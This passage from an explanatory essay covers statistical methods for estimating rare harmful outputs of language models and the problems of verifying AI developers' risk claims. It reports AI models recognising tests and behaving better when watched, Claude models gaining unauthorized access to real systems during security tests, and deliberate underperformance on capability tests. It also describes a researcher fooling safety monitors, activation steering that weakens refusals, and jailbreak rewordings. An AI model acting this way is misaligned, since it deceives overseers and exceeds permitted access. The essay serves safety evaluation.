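| 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions, using questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each topic. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

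The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts missed by less than one power of ten, which is close enough to be useful, the others must have missed by well over three on average.

These tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without sampling any replies. A model can reveal the same information in many other words, so they also ran a smaller test. They sampled 100 to 500 full replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts' average error in this test was only 0.17 powers of ten, but the probabilities were much larger, and the forecasts still missed by an average of 17 percentage points.

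The worst query is not the only concern, because small risks add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1-in-100,000 chance of a harmful reply, there is a 63% chance of at least one, although no single query is dangerous. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

They used 1,000 test queries to forecast it for up to 500,000 queries, with an average error of 1.3 powers of ten. All these forecasts assume that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same source. An attacker who adapts to the model's refusals would break that assumption.

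### Sampling from an altered model

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) separates research on failures that few inputs cause from research on those that appear in only a few of the replies to the same input. Repeated sampling can reveal the second kind, but it takes a lot of computation. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply.

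The study reduces the cost with importance sampling, which means sampling from a system that fails more often and then correcting for the difference. The researchers find a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and weaken it so that the model refuses less. They sample $k$ replies $x_i$ from this altered model and calculate

$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

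where $h$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one. The fraction reduces the weight of replies that the alteration made more likely.

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful reply with probability 0.0001 and the altered model gives it with probability 0.2. Among 500 replies from the altered model, about 100 will be harmful. Each counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 of a failure, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's true rate. The standard error is about 9% of the estimate. With 500 replies from the original model instead, an evaluator would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful replies.

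The estimate is right on average if the altered model can produce all the original's harmful replies, but most individual estimates can still be far too low. Suppose the reply that the altered model gives 20% of the time has a probability of only 0.00001 in the original, while a second harmful reply has a probability of 0.00009. The alteration hardly affects the second reply, raising its probability only to 0.0001. In 95% of evaluations, 500 samples will miss the second reply, and the estimate will be about 0.00001, a tenth of the true risk. In most of the others, the second reply will appear once, count as 0.9 of a failure, and push the estimate to about 0.0018, 18 times too high. To reduce this danger, the researchers mix the altered model with the original, or switch back to the original after the first part of a reply, and search for the combination that should give the most stable estimates.

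The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples, and it could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The comparison left out requests that produced no harm in the 10,000 ordinary samples, so it doesn't test the method on much smaller probabilities.

A low estimate for one wording of a request is weak evidence about its overall risk, because harmless-looking changes of wording can raise the estimate enormously. For one request about how to belittle someone because of their gender, the estimate for the model Phi-4 was $5\times10^{-12}$, but the riskiest of 25 rewordings with the same meaning had an estimate of 0.0015. For a request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised the estimate from about 1 in a million to 19%.

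Importance sampling estimates how often the grader would flag the original model's replies, so it is still subject to the grader's errors. When harm is rare, false flags can make up most of the estimate. This version of the method also requires access to the model's internals, so an outside auditor can't use it on a closed model.

### Rarer still

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies failure probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion in small models with one to four layers. A failure is a rare input that makes the model output a particular token. Importance sampling that searches through possible inputs often finds none that produces the token, so it estimates the probability as zero.

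Their alternative, called splitting, breaks one rare event into a series of common ones. The evaluator keeps the 10% of cases closest to failure, makes varied copies of them, and repeats this with the copies until some cases fail. If that takes six rounds, the estimate is $0.1^6$, or 1 in a million. Parulekar and Liu vary the model's internal activity instead of its text, so their estimate also depends on how well a statistical model describes normal activity.

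Their method often scored best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, but a rival method that tends to overestimate could score better when underestimates were penalized more. The Itakura–Saito loss, which earlier work used to compare these estimators, penalizes underestimates more heavily than overestimates, unlike the log score. However, it becomes infinite when an estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu therefore propose a proper score that stays finite and lets the evaluator choose which error to penalize more. For catastrophic failures, an evaluator may well prefer a method that tends to overestimate, provided everyone who uses its estimates knows about this tendency.

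### Bounds that come with a guarantee

A bound limits the error under stated assumptions, which an estimate alone does not do. Nazeri and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on the probability of harm for a fixed prompt.

The upper bound on the failure rate is calculated in the usual way from a sample of replies. It holds with the chosen confidence, such as 95%, if the replies are independent draws from the same model with the same settings.

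The lower bound is new and needs no confidence level. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying these along a reply gives the probability of the whole reply. The method searches for harmful replies and adds up their probabilities. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm, because it only leaves out harmful replies that the search missed. The search uses the model's internal activity to guess which partial replies will turn harmful. Poor guesses make the bound less useful, but it is still valid. The guarantee depends on the classifier that labels replies as harmful, and on the assumption that once a reply becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows.

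In one experiment, they asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted any reply that named one of three chemicals as harmful. At one setting, the lower bound was $6\times10^{-7}$ and the upper bound was 4.9%, a range of nearly five powers of ten. The upper bound was high because the computing budget allowed only about 70 sampled replies.

*BEAVER* (2025) calculates guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the risk of an unacceptable reply by adding up the probabilities of the acceptable and unacceptable replies found so far. If the acceptable replies total 99.2% and the unacceptable ones 0.01%, the risk is between 0.01% and 0.8%. To show that the risk is below 1 in a million, however, the search would have to find acceptable replies totalling more than 99.9999%.

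These bounds cover one prompt at a time. *Lumos* (2025) describes certificates for a whole distribution of prompts. The evaluator draws prompts independently from the distribution, counts the acceptable replies and calculates an interval that contains the true rate at a chosen confidence level. The guarantee doesn't extend to other distributions. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) shows how much a change of questions can matter for stated confidence. The researchers chose a confidence threshold on one set of questions, ARC, to keep the error rate among accepted answers at or below 20%. On another set, TruthfulQA, the same threshold gave an error rate of about 31% for Qwen2.5-7B and 50% for Llama 3.1 8B.

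### When the test lacks a rare kind of input

Even questions from a single source can produce forecasts that are much too low. Schwarzer and Niekum (*Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, 2026) applied Jones and colleagues' method to 85,601 prompts labeled toxic in a dataset of real chatbot conversations. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They then forecast the worst score in larger sets from 44 prompts at a time, and repeated this 200 times.

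The median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes for each of the eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. At each model's worst deployment size, the actual probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

The test was severe, since 44 prompts is less than half the smallest test set that Jones and colleagues used, and quoting each model's error at its worst deployment size makes the errors look larger. The forecast can also be too high or too low depending on the size of the test set. On a similar score for the smallest Qwen3 model, with deployment sets ten times the size of the test set, the average forecast was too low when made from 1,000 prompts but too high when made from 5,000 or 25,000. The results show that the forecast can fail badly on real prompts, but they don't show that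 it is always too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three causes. One is chance variation in which prompts end up in the test. Another is a tail that curves where the method assumes a straight line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The third is a rare, risky kind of input that appears in deployment but not in the test, which always makes the forecast too low.

Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that gets a harmful reply half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query, but a deployment of a million will contain about 100 and produce about 50 harmful replies. The line in the earlier table would give the worst query a 6.5% chance of getting a harmful reply, when the true chance is 50%. Fitting the line better wouldn't help, because the scores of ordinary queries may contain no information about the trick. Importance sampling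 and certain bounds don't help either if nobody applies them to such a query.

An evaluator can't rule out this problem by checking that the test resembles the deployment overall. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common measures of difference and still have very different worst cases. They don't establish how much of the error on real prompts came from missing kinds of input.

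### Training models to fail predictably

A forecaster can't use information that the test scores don't contain, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecaster. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. They use the test scores to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, measure the error and adjust the model to reduce it.

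A model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous, for example if the risk of ordinary inputs rose to match that of the worst ones. This happened in a version without a safeguard, where the highest held-out probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5 while the forecast improved. The main method therefore uses a score to adjust the model only when the adjustment would lower that score.

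In one experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret. Optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while ordinary safety training and correcting the forecast afterwards each reduced it by a factor of less than 6. In a second experiment, with an agent that had to avoid traps in a maze-like grid, the error fell 14-fold, about as much as it did when the agent was simply trained to perform better.

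On the toxic prompts, the first attempts made the models answer ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version kept the replies normal and improved the forecast on 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, which makes the typical error about 44% smaller.

The remedy needs scores for a deployment-sized set of inputs during training. Schwarzer and Niekum tested it only on new examples of kinds the model had trained on. A trick nobody has thought of will be missing from both the training sets and the test. A model may also learn to lower the measured score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply. The researchers checked for this in the password experiment by sampling longer replies, and found no leaks from the trained model.

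### Comparing stated risk with the estimate

Before checking a stated probability against an estimate, the evaluator has to make sure that both describe the same event. A developer's figure for the average reply can't be compared directly with a forecast for the worst query. When the events match, the evaluator checks where the stated probability falls in the estimated range. The next table applies this check to several probabilities that a system might state, using the range from the explosives prompt, $6\times10^{-7}$ to 4.9%.

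| Stated chance of harm | Position | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | Below the range | Too low by a factor of at least 6,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Inside | Neither confirmed nor refuted |
| 1 in 1,000 | Inside | Neither confirmed nor refuted |
| 10% | Above the range | Too high, with the confidence of the upper bound |

A range of nearly five powers of ten can therefore still show that an extreme claim is wrong. It can't confirm a moderate one, because 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 both fit despite differing a hundredfold. Nothing in the evidence favours the middle of the range, which is about 1 in 6,000 on a logarithmic scale.

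An evaluator often needs to move only one end of the range. If a precaution is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is above 0.1%, the range doesn't settle whether to take it. About 3,700 independent replies without harm would lower the upper bound to 0.1% and show that the precaution isn't worthwhile for this prompt. The decision would then be the same whether the risk was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, so the evaluator wouldn't need the 3.7 million replies it would take to lower the bound to 1 in a million.

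Jones and colleagues' forecasts don't come with an uncertainty range, but their past errors give a rough idea of one. Suppose a developer states that one reply in a million is harmful, which implies a 9.5% chance of at least one harmful reply in 100,000 queries. An extrapolated forecast of 60% would suggest that the claim is too optimistic but wouldn't refute it, because an average error of 1.3 powers of ten is a factor of 20, so the true figure could easily be 3%. If the developer had stated one in a billion, the implied chance would be 0.01%. The same forecast would then be 6,000 times as high, which is strong evidence of overconfidence, though not proof, given how far the worst forecasts missed.

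An evaluator can calculate an occurrence ratio for a set of prompts without seeing any failures, by replacing the number of observed failures with the sum of the estimated failure probabilities. Suppose a system states a 1-in-10,000 chance of harm for each of 1,000 prompts, or 0.1 expected failures in total. If importance sampling estimates a 10% chance for three of the prompts and close to zero for the rest, the estimates add up to about 0.3 and the ratio is about 3. Because those three prompts account for almost all of the total, another 1,000 prompts could give a very different ratio.

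The estimates need verification too. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares predictions made from samples of real traffic with the rates of misbehaviour that followed the release of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the predictions were more accurate than assuming no change. For smaller changes, they were more accurate in only 3 of 9. This is ordinary forecast verification, but it works only for misbehaviour common enough to count. Checking an estimate of 1 in 10 million this way would require grading hundreds of millions of post-release conversations.

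## Where AI evaluation differs from weather forecasting

Verification works for weather because outcomes arrive daily, anyone can observe them, the climate changes slowly, and the atmosphere doesn't react to forecasts. Each of these conditions fails to some degree for AI systems. Catastrophes that have never happened provide no outcomes to check against, so evaluators need other evidence.

### Outcomes that stay private or never arrive

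Anyone with a rain gauge can check a forecast of rain on Tuesday by Wednesday, but the outcome of a chatbot's advice about a rash may never be known, because the user gets better or worse without telling anyone. When somebody does record the outcome, it is usually the chatbot's developer, which may have reasons to keep it private.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers can't check how the evidence led to those conclusions. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that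 outside investigators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the conclusions and the investigators.

Forecasts can be verified without being made public. The US Weather Bureau scored its trial rain forecasts in the 1960s without publishing them. An AI company could give its forecasts to an outside evaluator before the outcomes are known. The evaluator would then check the outcomes of a random sample of cases and publish the score. This works only if the evaluator receives every forecast and the cases whose outcomes can't be checked resemble the others.

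An AI company shouldn't choose what to score when its own system is evaluated. Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, point out that anyone who supplies forecasts has an incentive to overrate them. Objective scores don't remove this incentive, because the supplier can still pick the measure, variables and period that make its forecasts look best.

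### Models that change within months

A weather service can learn from years of forecasts if its forecasting system stays the same. AI developers replace their models much sooner. Suppose a model gives fatal dosing advice once in a million answers and handles 100,000 dosing questions a month. If its developer replaces it after four months, the model will have produced 0.4 such failures on average. Pooling the records of five such versions would give about two failures, but from five different systems.

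AI weather models are a case where only the forecaster changes quickly, since the atmosphere is the same for old and new models. New versions keep appearing, and published tests cover a few years at most, which is a short period for judging weather. Bröcker and colleagues, who call the evaluation of these models a moving target, recommend a standard set of scores and physical checks that evaluators can run promptly on every version. They also suggest lengthening the record by testing new models on past weather. But if everyone uses the same test data, developers may tune their models to it.

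A good test record means less for an AI model than for a physics-based one. Engineers build physical balances, such as the conservation of mass, into a physics-based model, so a violation reveals a mistake in the design or the code. An AI model has to learn these balances from data, and it may violate them in a new case even if it respected them in every case tested. When Storm Ciarán hit Europe in November 2023, AI models generally got its track right but not the strength of its winds. Storms that form this way are common in the training data, so it is unclear how well the models would handle more unusual ones.

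Numerical scores can also miss errors that are obvious to a person. Bröcker and colleagues give the example of rain over deserts, which skilled people typically notice on the maps. They conclude that AI forecasts should be evaluated at least as thoroughly as physics-based ones, and arguably more so. They also ask whether it is circular to evaluate a model with the score used to train it. The question applies equally to language models trained with a reward based on the Brier score.

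AI evaluators can test an old and a new model on the same emergency a thousand times each and compare the results, while meteorologists can't rerun past weather. This requires keeping the test cases out of the training data and replacing them as people find new uses for the model. METR (2026) has adopted periodic assessments of whole companies so that its work doesn't depend on the release date of a single model.

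### Users who search for weak spots

Some users deliberately look for requests that a model handles badly, whereas a storm's path doesn't depend on where forecasts are worst. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards, and ordinary users hit on it at random. A monitor that states a 0.01% chance of failure is then calibrated. If someone finds the wording and posts it online, and 1% of requests then use it, the failure rate rises to about 1%, a hundred times the stated probability, although the model hasn't changed. The importance-sampling experiments showed how much an attacker can gain from rewording alone.

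The best way to account for deliberate attacks is to test with people who are trying to make the system fail, and to report how much effort they put in. A result such as "no success in 800 hours" is better evidence about attackers than an average failure rate on ordinary requests. Applying it to real attackers still means assuming they are no more skilled or persistent than the testers. Twenty testers working 40 hours each would put in 800 hours, but 10,000 curious users trying for an hour each would put in more than twelve times as much.

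### Confidence that changes what people check

A hurricane warning can change how many people die, but it doesn't change the wind, so forecasters can verify the wind speed they predicted. Similarly, an AI system's stated confidence can change how much harm its errors do, because it can affect whether anyone checks the answer.

Suppose a calibrated assistant gives 1,000 answers with 99% confidence and 1,000 with 80%. Ten of the first group and 200 of the second are wrong. Nurses check only the answers given with 80% confidence and catch 95% of the errors, so ten wrong answers from each group reach patients. An evaluator who counts harmed patients would find the same rate in both groups and might conclude that the confidence levels were useless, even though the nurses used them to decide which answers to check.

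Evaluators can avoid this mistake by grading the answers themselves, but checking also affects which errors they learn about. If only one in ten unchecked errors is ever discovered, the record will show one error among the 1,000 answers stated at 99%. The assistant will seem right 99.9% of the time, and so slightly underconfident. The remedy is to review a random sample of answers at every confidence level, including the highest, with reviewers who can't see the stated confidence.

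The problem is harder to avoid with forecasts about a whole system. A developer who believes a release has a 5% chance of causing a disaster may cancel it, and then nobody learns whether 5% was right.

### Models that recognise a test

Measuring the weather doesn't change it, but a model may behave better when it recognises a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute disagreed about whether better training or awareness of being tested explained why newer models had behaved better than an earlier one in security tests. In a March review of an Anthropic report on sabotage, METR (2026) saw a risk that such awareness had weakened the results of the company's alignment assessment, which looks for harmful goals and behaviour. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists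 as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Test recognition makes a clean record less informative. Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of the tests and always behaves well in those. By the rule of three, $n$ tests without a failure then put the failure rate in real use below about

$$\frac{3}{(1-r)\,n}$$

With 30,000 tests and $r=0.9$, the bound is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. It is weaker still if the model recognises tests most easily in the most dangerous situations.

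Evaluators can build tests from real traffic and compare the model's failure rate on them with its failure rate in deployment logs. A much higher rate in the logs would suggest that the tests are unrepresentative or that the model recognises them as tests. This comparison works only for misbehaviour that is common enough to be counted in the logs. For rare, dangerous misbehaviour, evaluators have to assume that a model which can't tell tests for mild misbehaviour from real use can't recognise tests for dangerous misbehaviour either.

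### Events that have never happened

In 2022 the risk theorist Nassim Taleb and colleagues criticised the research on "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. They argued that yes-or-no questions in "sports-like tournaments" are unsuitable for assessing extreme risks. This criticism matters for AI because claims about catastrophic risk often rest on somebody's judgement.

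Taleb's position is strongest when losses have a heavy tail. Two businesses might each have a 1% chance of losing more than 1 million dollars. If a loss exceeds that amount, the chance that it also exceeds $t$ million dollars is $t^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha=3$ for one business and $\alpha=1.1$ for the other.

| | $\alpha=3$ | $\alpha=1.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss above 1 million | 1% | 1% |
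| Average size of such a loss | 1.5 million | 11 million |
| Share of expected loss above the mark that comes from losses over 100 million | 0.01% | 63% |

A forecaster who always states 1% is perfectly calibrated for both businesses and gets the same expected Brier score for each, although one business has seven times as much to lose. At $\alpha=1.1$, most of the expected loss comes from events that occur about once in 16,000 forecasts, so even a long and excellent record may contain none of them. Scoring the full range of losses helps, but Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem shows that no proper score can guarantee a correct tail.

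Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments had a different purpose, which was to give US intelligence agencies better answers to questions that would soon resolve. Experts chose questions with a likelihood between 10% and 90%. On more than 400 such questions over four years, the superforecasting team's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors. Tetlock and colleagues accept that the benefit of their methods should shrink towards zero as events get rarer, and say that nobody knows where it becomes negligible.

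Precaution still requires probability judgments. Taleb and colleagues concede that some claims of risk are frivolous, and they limit their precautionary rule to systemic risks with heavy tails. But someone has to decide which claims are frivolous. Otherwise, anyone with a worst-case story about genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider could veto them. The cost-loss model leads to the same conclusion. If a catastrophe would cost a million times as much as preventing it, prevention is worthwhile when the catastrophe's probability exceeds 1 in a million, so people who disagree about whether to act may be disagreeing about whether the probability is that high.

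Tetlock and colleagues use curves of hits against false alarms to separate the forecaster's job from the policymaker's. Forecasters try to get more hits for a given number of false alarms, while policymakers decide how many false alarms to accept. In their illustration, catching 84% of events means a false alarm rate of 50% for superforecasters and 67% for ordinary forecasters. This gain is useful when events are common. If the same rates held for an event with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, superforecasters would raise about 600 false alarms for each hit and ordinary forecasters about 800, and few policymakers could act on either group's forecasts.

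Tetlock and colleagues are right that a decision needs a probability, but Taleb is also right that success on common questions is little evidence that probabilities for very rare, extreme events are accurate. Extreme value theory, which Taleb and colleagues prefer, can't provide that evidence for a new kind of catastrophe, because it extrapolates from milder events of the same kind.

Suppose a company says "the risk of catastrophe from this model is low". To be useful, the claim has to state what counts as a catastrophe, over what period, and roughly how probable "low" is. A 1% risk and a 1-in-10,000 risk could both be called low, but they justify very different precautions. Waiting is unlikely to show which figure is right. A period without a catastrophe is only 1.01 times as likely under the smaller risk as under the larger one, and ten catastrophe-free years rule out only annual risks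 above about 26%. Readers therefore have to judge the claim almost entirely by the argument for it.

### METR's review of a claim of low risk

Anthropic made a claim of this kind in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. It gave a rating of "low" to the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models pursue harmful aims their developers didn't intend. The previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

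Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

They guessed that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

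Anthropic's argument consists of eight claims, which evaluators can check by counting to very different degrees. The table covers the main ones.

| Claim | What evaluators can count | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities | Successes on difficult tasks | Whether a model failed on purpose |
| Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Incidents in the logs, by severity | Harm more severe than any seen so far |
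| Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about is very unlikely | Earlier models in which nobody found any | Whether the tests could have found it |
| Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm in most cases considered | Simulated attacks that the safeguards stop | Attacks that nobody simulated |
| The list of threats is sufficient | Nothing directly | Threats missing from the list |

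Even where evaluators have cases to count, there may be few of them. Anthropic partly bases its claim about unknown misalignment on its experience with earlier models. If a company had 20 earlier models and none was severely misaligned, the exact calculation that the rule of three approximates would put the rate below 14% with 95% confidence. That limit is far too high to support "very unlikely". The calculation also treats the models as independent, although a company's models often share data and training methods.

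In its review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, METR (2025) agreed that the risk was low, partly because of limited capabilities. Limited capability is easier to test than good intentions. An evaluator can give a model the tasks that a catastrophe would require and see whether it fails, though this only works if the model is trying. But the evidence stops applying as models improve, so a more capable successor needs a new argument even if no catastrophe has occurred in the meantime.

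### What can stand in for outcomes

Near misses are the most obvious substitute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. Anthropic later found a fourth in transcripts this search had missed, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

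Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 120 million, but that rate is a poor measure of how a model behaves when it can do harm, because many of the transcripts may have offered no opportunity to do so. If only 400 transcripts offered a real opportunity, the rate among them would be 1%. All four incidents also came from tests built by the same partner. The search found all four known incidents again, but this shows with 95% confidence only that it catches at least 47% of such incidents, assuming the unknown ones are as easy to find. Claude was also reviewing other Claude models, which may share its blind spots.

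Using near misses to estimate the risk of disaster assumes that both have the same causes and that evaluators know how often the last barrier fails. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Fixing the network settings could stop the incidents without making the models less willing to do harm. Evaluators therefore need to record the models' opportunities to do harm as well as the incidents, or they may credit the model with a drop in incidents that was due to better security.

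Milder failures can also be early signs of severe ones. Anthropic had described both model problems in documents published with earlier models, before it reported the break-ins. Extrapolating from mild failures to catastrophic ones assumes that both have the same causes. That assumption fails for a model that behaves well until it has a chance to succeed at something worse, because it would produce no mild failures to count.

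Simulated attacks can test the safeguards directly. According to METR's June 2026 progress report, one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to defeat the monitors. That conclusion assumes that a model would have to plan in writing that the monitors can read, and that it is no better than the researcher at defeating them.

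Evaluators can check the argument behind a risk rating without waiting for a failure. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR also considered the survey too small and its questions too coarse. It said it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the rating because later tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields. Nobody could have distinguished the weak argument from the better one using a record that showed only "no catastrophe". In another case, according to the blog post on the August report, Anthropic revised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in a classifier, which showed that the original argument was faulty.

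This check assumes that the argument covers every important route to disaster, so it has the same weakness as testing on a set that lacks a rare kind of input. Combining probabilities also requires care because they may depend on each other. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned without anyone knowing, and safeguards fail to stop 40% of dangerously misaligned models. Multiplying gives a risk of 0.8%. But a model that can fool the alignment tests may also be good at fooling the monitors. If safeguards fail to stop 90% of the misaligned models that pass the tests, the risk is 1.8%.

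Finally, forecasters can predict warning signs that should appear before a catastrophe, as Tetlock and colleagues suggest for geopolitical risks. A company might state the chance that its next search will find a break-in at least as serious as the last, and an outside evaluator could score a series of such forecasts. Good scores would support the company's judgement about catastrophe only if skill at predicting warning signs carries over to predicting catastrophes. The signs also need clear definitions. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated AI research since its previous report, so forecasts made under the two reports would refer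 to different events.
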